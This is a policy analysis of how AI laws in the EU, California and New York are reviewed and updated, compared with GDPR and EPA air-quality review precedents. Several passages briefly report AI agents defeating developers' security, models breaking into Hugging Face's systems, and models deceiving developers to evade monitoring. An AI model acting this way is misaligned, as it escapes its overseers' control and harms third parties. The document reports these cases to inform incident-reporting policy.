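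The change to the Act's rule on AI literacy rested on even less published evidence. The original text obliged companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, while the new text requires them only to take measures that support it. To justify the change, the preamble cites stakeholders' experience and "data" on compliance burdens, without identifying the data. By contrast, the Commission rejected a broader ban on emotion recognition because there was no empirical evidence that rules not yet in force would fail.

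This difference is partly legal. When the Commission amends Annex III by delegated act, it must satisfy Article 7, and a court could annul the delegated act if it did not. Parliament and the Council can change the AI Act for any reason the EU treaties permit. Evidence for legislators therefore needs to be timely and relevant to the bill they are considering, and it may influence them even if it would not meet the Commission's standards for a review.

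Time pressure also helped the omnibus. The high-risk requirements would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026, and the negotiators aimed to adopt the omnibus before that date, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The deadlines in Article 112 create no such pressure, because nothing in the Act changes automatically if the Commission misses one.

### Renewing the delegated powers

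The Commission's delegated powers, including those over Annex III and the compute threshold, have their own schedule under Article 97. The first five-year period ends around 1 August 2029, and the Commission must report on how it has used the powers at least nine months earlier, by about 1 November 2028. The powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends, by about 1 May 2029. The omnibus added two powers, on overlaps with product safety law and on the classification of bodies that assess AI systems. The five-year period for these two powers began on 27 July 2026.

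Automatic renewal favours the Commission, because Parliament and the Council have to act to stop it. But they can use the report due in 2028 to ask why the Commission has or has not used its powers. If the compute threshold is still 10^25 FLOP by then, researchers could show which models it covers and whether they are still among the most advanced. If the Commission has never added a use to Annex III, a list of well-documented harms that met the test in Article 7 would give Parliament and the Council reason to ask why. Such evidence could support using the powers more often or taking them away.

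Parliament and the Council must decide whether to oppose renewal about three months before the evaluation of the whole Act is due. They will probably have the narrower reports from 2028, but unless the Commission finishes early, they will not know its overall view of the law.

Article 112 requires the yearly review only until the Commission's set period for holding these powers ends. If the powers are renewed, the reviews presumably continue. If Parliament or the Council blocks the renewal, the Commission could lose both its power to update Annex III and its duty to check every year whether the annex needs updating.

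## Contributing to the updates of California's and New York's frontier laws

The European Commission can itself change the AI Act's compute threshold, but no California agency can change the one in SB 53. Under section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. New York's Department of Financial Services must report on the RAISE Act from 2028, and it can write binding rules before then.

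### California's three definitions

The department reviews three definitions, and the California Legislature set a purpose for each. "Frontier model" should cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" should cover developers of those models who are themselves at the frontier. "Large frontier developer" should cover frontier developers that are "well-resourced", which currently means they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

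The definitions determine how much a company has to do. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations mainly has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, while a competitor with $600 million in revenue also has heavier duties on safety frameworks and risk assessments.

These purposes concern identifying frontier developers more than dangerous ones. Suppose a study showed that a model trained with 10^24 operations could help a novice make a biological weapon. The finding would be highly relevant to a law about catastrophic risk, but a threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover hundreds of models far from the frontier. The department could hardly recommend such a threshold under the current wording. Legislators could still act on the study, as the California Legislature anticipated in SB 53's findings.

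Evidence that the threshold has become too low fits the wording better. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that more models could cross 10^26 as computing advances and investment continues, which would bring in developers the law was not designed for. A list of models above the threshold, with a measure of how far each is behind the leading models, would show whether that has happened.

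The law's definitions are harder to apply to modified models. Suppose a start-up uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train. The result is still a frontier model, because the definition counts the original training as well as later changes. But the start-up does not appear to be a frontier developer, because it used far less than 10^26 operations itself. A study showing that fine-tuning with a small amount of compute removes such a model's safeguards would reveal a gap in the law. The department might not be able to recommend closing it, because a start-up like this is not at the frontier.

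### What the department must weigh

California's law lists five matters that the department must take into account, including similar thresholds used in international standards or in federal rules on catastrophic risk. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of California's law allow. The most useful evidence here is a comparison of which developers each definition would cover and miss. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is not a federal rule, and it is debatable whether one jurisdiction's law counts as an international standard, so a submission that relies on the threshold should explain why it is relevant.

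The department must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It doesn't have to follow that input, so a submission is more useful if it contains information the department could not easily get itself. For example, open-source developers could report how often they can find out how much compute went into a model they are modifying.

The other three criteria for a good definition are practical. Developers should be able to tell early whether the definition covers them, outsiders should be able to check this, and the definition should be simple to apply.

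Early determination means that a company can tell whether it is a frontier developer before it starts training or releases a model. Compute meets this criterion fairly well, but plans change. A developer might budget 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and expect later training to add 10%, for a total of 8.8 × 10^25. If the later training adds 30% instead, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, and the company unexpectedly crosses the 10^26 threshold and becomes a frontier developer. Comparing planned and actual compute across a few dozen training runs would show how often this happens. The large companies hold most of these figures, but academic and open-source groups could supply them for smaller models.

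People seldom test how simple a legal definition is to apply, though doing so is easy. Researchers could give the same ten model descriptions to several engineers and lawyers, ask each to decide whether the law covers each model, and record where they disagree. Participants are likely to disagree about synthetic data, because California's definition explicitly counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention the compute used to generate training data.

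Compute does worst on the criterion of whether outsiders can check it. Epoch AI's method has an average error of a factor of 2.2. At that error, an outsider's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations gives a range from about 6.8 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. A more accurate method with a published error rate would be directly relevant to this criterion, as would evidence that developers could prove their totals to an auditor without revealing how they trained the model.

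No single measure does well on all three, as this comparison of the main candidates suggests.

| Measure | Can a developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually, from its plans | Depends on which computation counts | Only roughly |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes, apart from deciding who is an affiliate | Easily for listed companies, with difficulty for private ones |
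| Spending on AI research and development | Usually, from its budget | Depends on which spending counts | Rarely, because few accounts list it separately |
| Tests of capability | No, because the model has to exist first | Depends on the tests | Yes, if they have access to the model |

The criteria therefore make it harder to justify replacing compute with capability tests, even though the tests track risk more closely. A proposal to keep compute as the main measure and add a capability test for models just below the threshold would be easier to defend. It would still need a way for developers to find out in time that their models were covered.

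### The first cycle

For its first review, the California Department of Technology collected input through an online form with a section for each definition and one for optional comments. Anyone could respond, including people with no affiliation. The department planned information sessions on how to submit. It also set up a mailing list, which is still the simplest way to hear about the next round.

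The department announced that it would review only input it received through the form before 1 June 2026, seven months before the report was due. For outsiders, that date was in effect the evidence cut-off. The department itself has more freedom, because the law requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments" and sets no cut-off. It could consider a September paper that it found on its own, but it would not review the same paper if the authors had emailed it in.

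The form's privacy notice says that the department may share all responses with the public and name the people who sent them, so a company employee could not really use the form to contribute anonymously. The notice also tells people not to include confidential or proprietary information. A researcher with figures that a developer supplied in confidence would have to get permission to publish them, or combine them with other companies' figures so that nobody could identify the source.

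By early December 2026 the department did not appear to have published the submissions or its report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists a due date every January until 2039 but no filed report. The deadline is a few weeks away, so this is not a sign of delay, but nobody outside the department can yet tell what kind of submission influenced the report.

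### Why the department can only recommend

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the same review binding. According to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), a regulation by the state's Attorney General would have defined "large developer" from January 2027. If the Attorney General had not adopted one by then, the threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until one was ready.

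The Attorney General would have had to weigh almost exactly the same five matters that the department now weighs. They are so practical partly because legislators first wrote them for an official who would set an enforceable threshold.

Even that draft would not have let the Attorney General extend the definition to poorly resourced developers, or to those significantly behind the frontier, without new legislation. If the Attorney General found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he or she would have had to promptly send the legislature a proposal. Section 22757.14 contains no equivalent duty, so the draft would have made it clearer than the law does where to send the study of the 10^24 model.

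By September, the bill no longer included the rulemaking power. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its removal among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature now has to adopt any change to the definitions.

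Orrick describes the law as designed to evolve, which is true of the yearly review but only partly true of the definitions. If the legislature ignores the department's report, the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million stay in force. Even if a researcher persuades the department, the legislature must still pass an ordinary bill to change them. This arrangement has some merit, since deciding who must comply is a political decision as well as a technical one, but it makes the yearly review much less responsive than its schedule suggests.

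SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. The enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, kept the yearly update by regulation, contrary to Arnold and Bernardo's description of the final draft. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) would have required the Government Operations Agency to update two compute thresholds, one for training a model and one for fine-tuning it, with the approval of a new nine-member board.

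The confusion may come from an earlier version, the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, which gave the power to a Frontier Model Division. The enrolled bill no longer included the division, and a reader could easily have assumed that its power was gone too.

The enrolled bill also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure, which rose only with inflation. If $100 million bought 2 × 10^26 operations, cutting the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have covered no additional models, because models between those thresholds would have cost less than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, the agency could have raised the effective compute threshold but not lowered it.

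SB 1047 also set a different legal test. It told the agency to cover models that "pose significant risk" of critical harms, and to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous. Evidence of a dangerous model would have been central to that review. Under SB 53, the department has to connect such evidence to the question of who is at the frontier.

### A faster review by the governor

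While the department was preparing its report, the governor started a second review with a much shorter deadline. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI had asked in August for amendments to SB 53 that would expand its safeguards. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

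The order cites apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It asks the agency to examine placing independent evaluators inside large developers, having outsiders verify the developers' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents.

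The agency worked with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, and the governor published its recommendations on 18 November. They include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

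At least one of the report's recommendations overlaps with the department's review. The report recommends that heavy investment in AI research and development should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would cover a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little. The auditing non-profit AVERI agrees with the recommendation in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions published by the governor's office. The Department of Technology's parent, the Government Operations Agency, has therefore already taken a position on one of the three definitions, and the department seems unlikely to disagree in its own report.

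Researchers who want to support or oppose this change would need to find out which companies with less than $500 million in revenue train frontier models, and how much they spend on it. They would also need to propose a definition of AI research and development that a company could not get around by moving the spending to another budget.

The governor's review relied mainly on incidents, which became public in time for it to consider them. The department's intake window had closed on 1 June, before two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. But the order required consultation only with "national experts" and did not provide for public submissions. Outside researchers could contribute only if the experts already knew their published work or if they reached one of the experts during the two-month review.

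These are still recommendations and, like the department's, need legislation to take effect. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature, starting in January, on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. In early 2027, it could therefore be better to direct new evidence to bills on these subjects than to the next yearly review, especially for findings unrelated to the three definitions.

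### New York's office and its rules

The amended RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. Large frontier developers will pay proportional shares of the office's operating costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so it depends less on the state budget than most agencies do. The office can adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the law, a power that no California agency has over SB 53 as a whole.

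This probably does not let the office change the definitions. The statute contains the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and an agency implementing a law cannot normally contradict it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes a more specific power to set "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. A rule making developers explain what they changed after an incident would clearly fit that power. A rule on how to count training compute might also pass as implementation, but replacing 10^26 with 10^27 would almost certainly require legislation.

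| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends updates | Department of Technology | Department of Financial Services |
| What it can recommend changing | Three definitions | Any part of the RAISE Act |
| First recommendations | By 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Rulemaking | No general power | Rules to implement the law, including extra reporting |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
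| First summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027, by the Office of Emergency Services | From 1 January 2028, in the same report as the recommendations |

New York's yearly report, which goes to the governor and legislative leaders, has a much wider scope than California's. It must include aggregated information about incidents and any recommended updates to the law, and it can cover anything else the department considers relevant to frontier model safety. Someone with evidence that safety frameworks are too vague, or that 72 hours is too short for a useful incident report, could submit it to New York's office, but it would fall outside California's review of definitions.

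Rulemaking is the quicker way to use such evidence. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and accept public comments, usually for 60 days. The yearly report has no such comment period, so researchers would do well to contact the office while it is being set up in 2027. The strongest proposals will concern information that the office can require by rule and that would help it write its report. For example, if researchers found that past incident reports rarely recorded how a company first noticed the problem, the office could add a question about that to its form.

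The law also requires every large frontier developer that operates in New York to file a disclosure statement, and the department will publish a list of those that have filed. California uses the same thresholds, so the list will help researchers check both states' definitions. If a company known to train very large models is missing from the list, it would be worth investigating whether it has too little revenue, used less compute than people think, or failed to comply.

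### Incident reports as evidence

California's SB 53 is partly meant to produce its own evidence, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing such laws. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

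How much these summaries contain depends on what counts as a critical safety incident, and both states use a narrow definition:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
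- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception by a model is the only type of incident in SB 53 that doesn't require actual harm, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted as a loss of control unless it had injured someone. It might have counted as deception, but the developer makes that judgment first. The July 2025 draft of the bill would have covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any loss of control that damaged someone's money or property, but legislators then removed most of the incidents that could have served as early warnings.

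The first summaries may therefore contain very few incidents, and a low number would be poor evidence that frontier models are safe. Researchers can help by cataloguing known escapes from test environments and assessing which ones each state's law would cover. Legislators could then see what a wider definition would add. The governor's order asked for a wider definition that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

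The data are also biased in a way that matters for the compute threshold, because developers must report incidents only for frontier models. SB 53 encourages them to report incidents for smaller models but does not require it. If every incident in a summary involved a model above 10^26 operations, smaller models might be safer, or developers might not have reported their incidents because they didn't have to. The official figures therefore cannot justify a lower threshold on their own. Someone would also have to collect comparable data on incidents involving models below the current one.

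Incident counts also need to be compared with the number of models in use. If California recorded 12 incidents one year and 24 the next, while the number of frontier models in use grew from 40 to 80, the count would have doubled but the rate would have stayed at 0.3 incidents per model. Researchers who track model releases could supply the model counts. They should not add the two states' incident totals, because a developer may have to report the same incident to both, and anonymised summaries will make the duplicates hard to find.

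Members of the public can also report incidents. On California's form, run by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, they give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a frontier developer but can choose whether to review one from the public, and its yearly summary covers only incidents it has reviewed. Singer and colleagues list the method for sorting incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. A public report is more likely to be reviewed if it explains which part of the incident definition applies and includes evidence that an official can check.

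Researchers will not be able to examine the underlying reports. California exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from its public records law, and neither state's summaries may reveal trade secrets or endanger security. If the agencies want outside help with the analysis, their summaries could sort incidents into more detailed categories, such as the type of failure and how long it went unnoticed, without naming anyone. Researchers could improve every later summary by making a good case for those categories.

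California's timetable limits the use of this evidence in the first cycle, because the department's recommendations are due around the same day as the incident and whistleblower summaries. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General to pass reports on, so the department may see some of them earlier. If it doesn't, the incidents of 2026 can inform its recommendations only from the second cycle.

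### Other states and federal law

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's and New York's laws place similar duties on developers but differ in the duty to update the law, so before preparing evidence for Illinois, researchers should check which state agency, if any, has to review its law.

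A federal law could end these cycles or change what they cover. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in his policy framework he proposes that federal law override state laws, including those on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both the California and New York laws prime targets. The order does not repeal either law. Overriding them would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge, and until then state agencies still have to write their reports.

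A federal law could change the state laws even without preempting them. If the federal law defined frontier models by a different threshold, California's department would have to align its recommendations with that definition unless doing so conflicted with the state law's purposes. The most useful study would then identify the models the federal definition left out and test whether any of them posed a catastrophic risk.

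Both states can also accept federal incident reporting in place of their own. In New York, the federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that uses it must still send the state copies of its reports. The office would still receive incident data, but federal officials would decide what counted as an incident, so anyone with evidence for a wider definition would have to send it to them.

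## How often scheduled reviews change the rules

The reviews in AI laws are too new to judge, but legislators have put review clauses into other laws for decades, and auditors and academics have studied the results. Authorities often finish these reviews late, and years can pass before anyone acts on a finding that a rule needs changing. An American programme has the strongest record. The agency that runs it can both weigh the evidence and rewrite the rule, and outsiders can sue the agency if it fails to decide.

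### EU review clauses

Review clauses appear in 178 of the 240 laws that Parliament and the Council adopted under the EU's ordinary procedure between January 2022 and September 2024, according to Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke's *Review clauses in EU legislation* (2024). Parliament's research service has compiled inventories of these clauses since 2014 so that committees can see which reports the Commission owes them. The inventories list the Commission's obligations but not what it did about them, so they don't show how many review clauses led to a proposal.

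The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, has better evidence on delays. Its *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) sampled 133 reviews by four Commission departments from 2013 to 2016. Of the 85 checked against a legal deadline, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and about 16 months for full evaluations. The AI Act's first yearly report was nine months late, a shorter delay than either average.

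The Commission rarely explained the delays. Judging by agendas and minutes, Parliament reacted to only 17 of 77 reports within six months and the Council to 27, though both may have used others later. Most completed reviews (79 of 88) gave clear conclusions or next steps, but none of the four departments routinely reported whether it had taken those steps. The auditors did not count how many reviews led to new legislation.

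They found one case where ignoring a review probably mattered. In November 2013 the Commission acknowledged, in a review of its vehicle approval rules, that laboratory tests might understate what cars emit on the road. Two months later it published an impact assessment for new emissions rules that ignored this. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to pass laboratory tests and pollute far more in normal driving. Road tests might have exposed the cheating sooner.

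*Towards a regulatory cycle?* (van Golen and van Voorst, 2016) examined 225 impact assessments for updates to EU laws from 2003 to 2014 and found that only 33 used an earlier evaluation of the legislation. Officials used an evaluation only if it was finished before work on the impact assessment began. The figure is probably too pessimistic now. The Commission's own scrutiny board found that 75% of the impact assessments it checked in 2017 followed an earlier evaluation, up from 50% the year before.

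A review clause makes a review more likely. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese (2016), in *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, found that the Commission evaluates laws mainly when it is legally required to. Without that requirement, it often doesn't evaluate them. Van Voorst's *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission* (2018) reports that the Commission had never evaluated 58% of the major EU legislation from 2000 to 2004.

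Even a good evaluation that arrives in time may not lead to a change in the law. *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission*, by van Voorst and Zwaan, examines three high-quality evaluations, drawing on 19 interviews. The Commission proposed everything recommended in the evaluation of the rules on seeds, most of what was recommended in one on cooperation between consumer authorities, and no legislation after one on animal welfare. The researchers had expected political opposition to explain non-use, but the Commission sometimes followed recommendations that powerful actors opposed. It did not follow up an evaluation if its leaders considered the subject unimportant at a time when they wanted to propose fewer laws. Proposals can also fail to become law. Parliament rejected the one on seeds in 2014, and the Commission withdrew it.

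Revising a law can take years even after a review finds problems, as happened with REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. The Commission's 2018 evaluation found that the law worked but needed simplifying. The Commission promised a revision for 2022, postponed it to late 2023, dropped it from its 2024 programme and rescheduled it for late 2025, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Delayed REACH revision holding back promise of Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability*.

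The procedure may also change before the large AI Act evaluations begin. On 28 April 2026 the Commission proposed reforming its Better Regulation framework, partly to speed up legislation (EPICENTER, *Speed Over Substance*, 2026). Researchers planning for 2028 will need to check which consultation rules apply then.

### The GDPR's two evaluations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is probably the closest precedent for the AI Act. It is a broad law on digital technology, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and the Commission must evaluate it every four years. The first report was due in May 2020, two years after the law began to apply, and came out a month late. The Commission thought it was too early for definite conclusions and proposed no amendments. But it noted that differences between national procedures were slowing cross-border investigations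 and said it would explore lighter record-keeping for small companies that do little with personal data.

Both points eventually led to proposals. In July 2023 the Commission proposed common procedures for cross-border cases, after national authorities had sent it their own list of problems. Legislators adopted the rules in late 2025. The Commission made its proposal on record-keeping in May 2025, five years after the report.

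The second evaluation, in July 2024, was two months late. It concentrated on enforcement and help for small companies, and came without a proposal. In November 2025, on the same day as the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed much larger changes to the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data, which the evaluation had not recommended. A review seems able to put a specific and fairly modest repair on the agenda, though the repair may then wait for years. The larger changes came more from the Commission's campaign to simplify digital rules than from the evaluation.

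### Air-quality standards in the United States

US air pollution limits are the best-documented case of a scheduled review that can change a binding number. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national ambient air quality standards (NAAQS) for six common pollutants. It must review them at least every five years and revise them as appropriate. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes the steps. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant's effects, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. EPA's policy officials then consider whether the standard should change, and the head of the agency decides, without needing a vote in Congress.

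The most important of these standards covers particulate matter, the soot and dust that people inhale. The table shows EPA's decisions on the health-based standards since it set the first ones in 1971. EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* also lists these decisions.

| Decision | Years since the last one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16 | Limits apply to particles up to 10 micrometres, instead of all suspended particles |
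| 1997 | 10 | New limits for particles up to 2.5 micrometres |
| 2006 | 9 | Daily limit for those fine particles cut from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| 2012 | 6 | Yearly limit cut from 15 to 12 |
| 2020 | 8 | No change |
| 2024 | 3 | Yearly limit cut from 12 to 9, outside the normal cycle |

EPA never kept to the five-year schedule, but four of its five regular reviews changed the standard. The reviews also changed what EPA measured, after studies showed that smaller particles do most of the harm. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as quickly without the reviews. The schedule also helped produce the evidence, because Congress funded a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews and gave it more money than EPA had asked for.

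EPA kept the health-based standards for the other five pollutants when it last reviewed them, in 2020 for ozone, 2019 for sulphur dioxide, 2018 for nitrogen oxides, 2016 for lead and 2011 for carbon monoxide, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). All five are now overdue for another review. So the latest regular reviews left the health-based standards for all six pollutants unchanged, and the only change since came when EPA reopened a decision early. Keeping a standard can be the right response to the evidence.

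For the 2020 decision on particulate matter, EPA's scientists covered studies published up to about January 2018, almost three years before the agency decided. When a new administration reopened the decision in 2021, the scientists added a supplement covering studies up to March 2021. The first cut-off therefore kept 2019 papers out of the regular review, but the early review could consider them.

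The advice had changed as well. In 2018 EPA had dismissed the panel of particulate specialists that normally assisted the outside committee, and the committee then split over whether to change the yearly limit. After the change of administration, EPA appointed new members, most of whom recommended a limit between 8 and 10. Better evidence and a different choice of experts both contributed to the lower limit, but it is hard to say how much each mattered.

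### Deadlines and lawsuits

EPA misses its deadlines about as often as the Commission does. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group critical of the agency, reported in *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* that 196 of 200 rules EPA had issued since 1993 under three clean-air programmes were late, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years.

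Members of the public can sue EPA when it misses a review deadline. McCray and colleagues note that EPA began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. In April 2022, environmental groups filed a *Complaint* (2022) because EPA had missed its deadlines for reviewing the standards that protect crops and ecosystems from nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and particulate matter. A settlement gave the agency until December 2024, when it tightened the standard for sulphur and kept the other two.

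A court can order EPA to finish an overdue review, but it cannot make the agency choose a stricter standard. Jenner & Block reported in April 2026 that, for this reason, environmental groups have stopped suing over late reviews. They expect to dislike the current administration's decisions, so they would rather the reviews stay unfinished.

Courts can also protect a change after it is made. Under the Trump administration, EPA stopped defending its 2024 limit and asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike it down. The court upheld the limit on 26 June 2026. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the ruling as a refusal to let the government change a rule without a valid administrative procedure.

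The same ruling may make standards easier to change. Industry groups argued that EPA had no authority to reconsider its 2020 decision early, but they lost, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) thinks EPA can now reopen a standard early with less analysis than a regular review requires, which would help an administration that wants weaker limits as much as one that wants stricter limits. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

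### A survey of American programmes

Few American programmes work like the air standards. McCray and colleagues looked for cases of "planned adaptation", in which an agency commits in advance to reconsidering a rule and systematically gathers new evidence for that decision. Of the 32 candidates they found through a lawyers' report, officials' suggestions and their own searches, five qualified: air quality, aviation safety, drug safety and two programmes on nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals.

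More than half of the candidates failed because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because they involved only minor rules. Six were promises, apparently not kept, to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. Others did the reverse. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule.

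The researchers found their 32 candidates informally and looked mainly at health, safety and the environment, so five out of 32 is not a success rate. A more useful finding is that, in all five, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. The researchers also note that pressure for such arrangements tends to come from outside the agency. For example, Congress imposed the five-year reviews on EPA.

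The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes without waiting for a scheduled review, but it cannot write rules. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics had accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

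### The 2023 executive order on AI

The US government briefly had the power to update compute thresholds for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also required reports on very large computing clusters. These figures were provisional, as the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, as needed.

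The Commerce Department could therefore move the thresholds without Congress, but it had no fixed date for doing so. In September 2024 it proposed a rule and took comments for a month. The proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations and raised the minimum networking speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department adopted the rule.

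The order lasted less than 15 months, so nobody learned whether regular updates would have worked. An update power in an executive order is vulnerable because the next president can cancel the order in a day. EPA's duty to review air standards, by contrast, is in a statute and has stayed in force through every change of president since 1980.

### Why some reviews change rules

The cases above are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, and the air programme combines most of the promising ones. But the power to act without new legislation seems to matter a great deal. EPA can turn evidence into a binding limit in one procedure, whereas the Commission took five years to turn its idea about GDPR record-keeping into just a proposal. The Commission can also change the AI Act's Annex III and compute threshold without new legislation, though it has not yet revised the threshold. California's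 Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The transport safety board's record suggests that recommendations can work too, if they come from a respected body and accompany its explanation of a particular disaster.

Deadlines matter less when no one can enforce them. In the EU, governments and institutions can sue the Commission for failing to act, and this has worked at least once. The Commission had until December 2013 to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. It missed the date, saying it needed an impact assessment first. Sweden sued, with support from Parliament, the Council and several other governments, and won in December 2015. The Commission adopted the criteria for biocides in 2017.

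A government could try the same if the Commission failed to deliver a yearly review of the AI Act. This would be much harder with the compute threshold, because the Commission has no deadline for changing it. Researchers and campaign groups generally cannot bring such cases in the EU themselves, so they would need to persuade a government or Parliament to do it.

Outside experts and regular data make it harder for an authority to ignore what has changed. The AI Act's scientific panel could serve the same role as EPA's outside committee, but the Act does not require it to publish a regular assessment of the evidence on the threshold. The European Court of Auditors found that 73 of 102 EU laws required member states to monitor how the law was working, but that many reviewers still asked for better data. The Commission normally wants at least three years of data before an evaluation, yet Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke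 found that 40 of the 150 recent laws requiring a full review or evaluation scheduled the first one after only two years.

### Whether to wait for evidence

If later evidence changes rules this slowly, legislators have to decide how much evidence to require before they first act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence favours inaction. They do not think the available evidence is a fair sample of the risks, because companies choose what to disclose about their models, researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and unprecedented harms have left no record. They also note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. They want governments to start with rules that uncover evidence, such as requirements to report incidents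 and register models.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and co-authors defend evidence-based policy but, like the California report, want policy to generate evidence as well as use it. They recommend disclosure, monitoring of harms, testing before release, and legal protection for outside researchers. They also warn against treating incomplete evidence as a reason to do nothing. The two groups would support many of the same laws and differ mostly in how suspicious they are of requests for more evidence.

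The best reply to Casper and colleagues is that a rule based on weak evidence can target the wrong thing for years. EPA's 1971 standards counted all suspended particles, and the agency took 16 years to switch to counting only the smaller ones. An AI law that chose the wrong measure might burden harmless models for just as long. Still, the 1971 standards probably did some good in the meantime, and EPA might have learned less if it had waited for the right measure before regulating.

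One objection to Bommasani and co-authors is that producing evidence does not oblige anyone to use it. The Commission had the finding about emissions tests in 2013 and left it out of its next assessment. A year's delay also matters more in AI than in most fields, because training compute is growing so quickly. Defenders of their approach can answer that the laws that pass are those that mainly require disclosure. California's governor, for example, vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed SB 53, a disclosure law.

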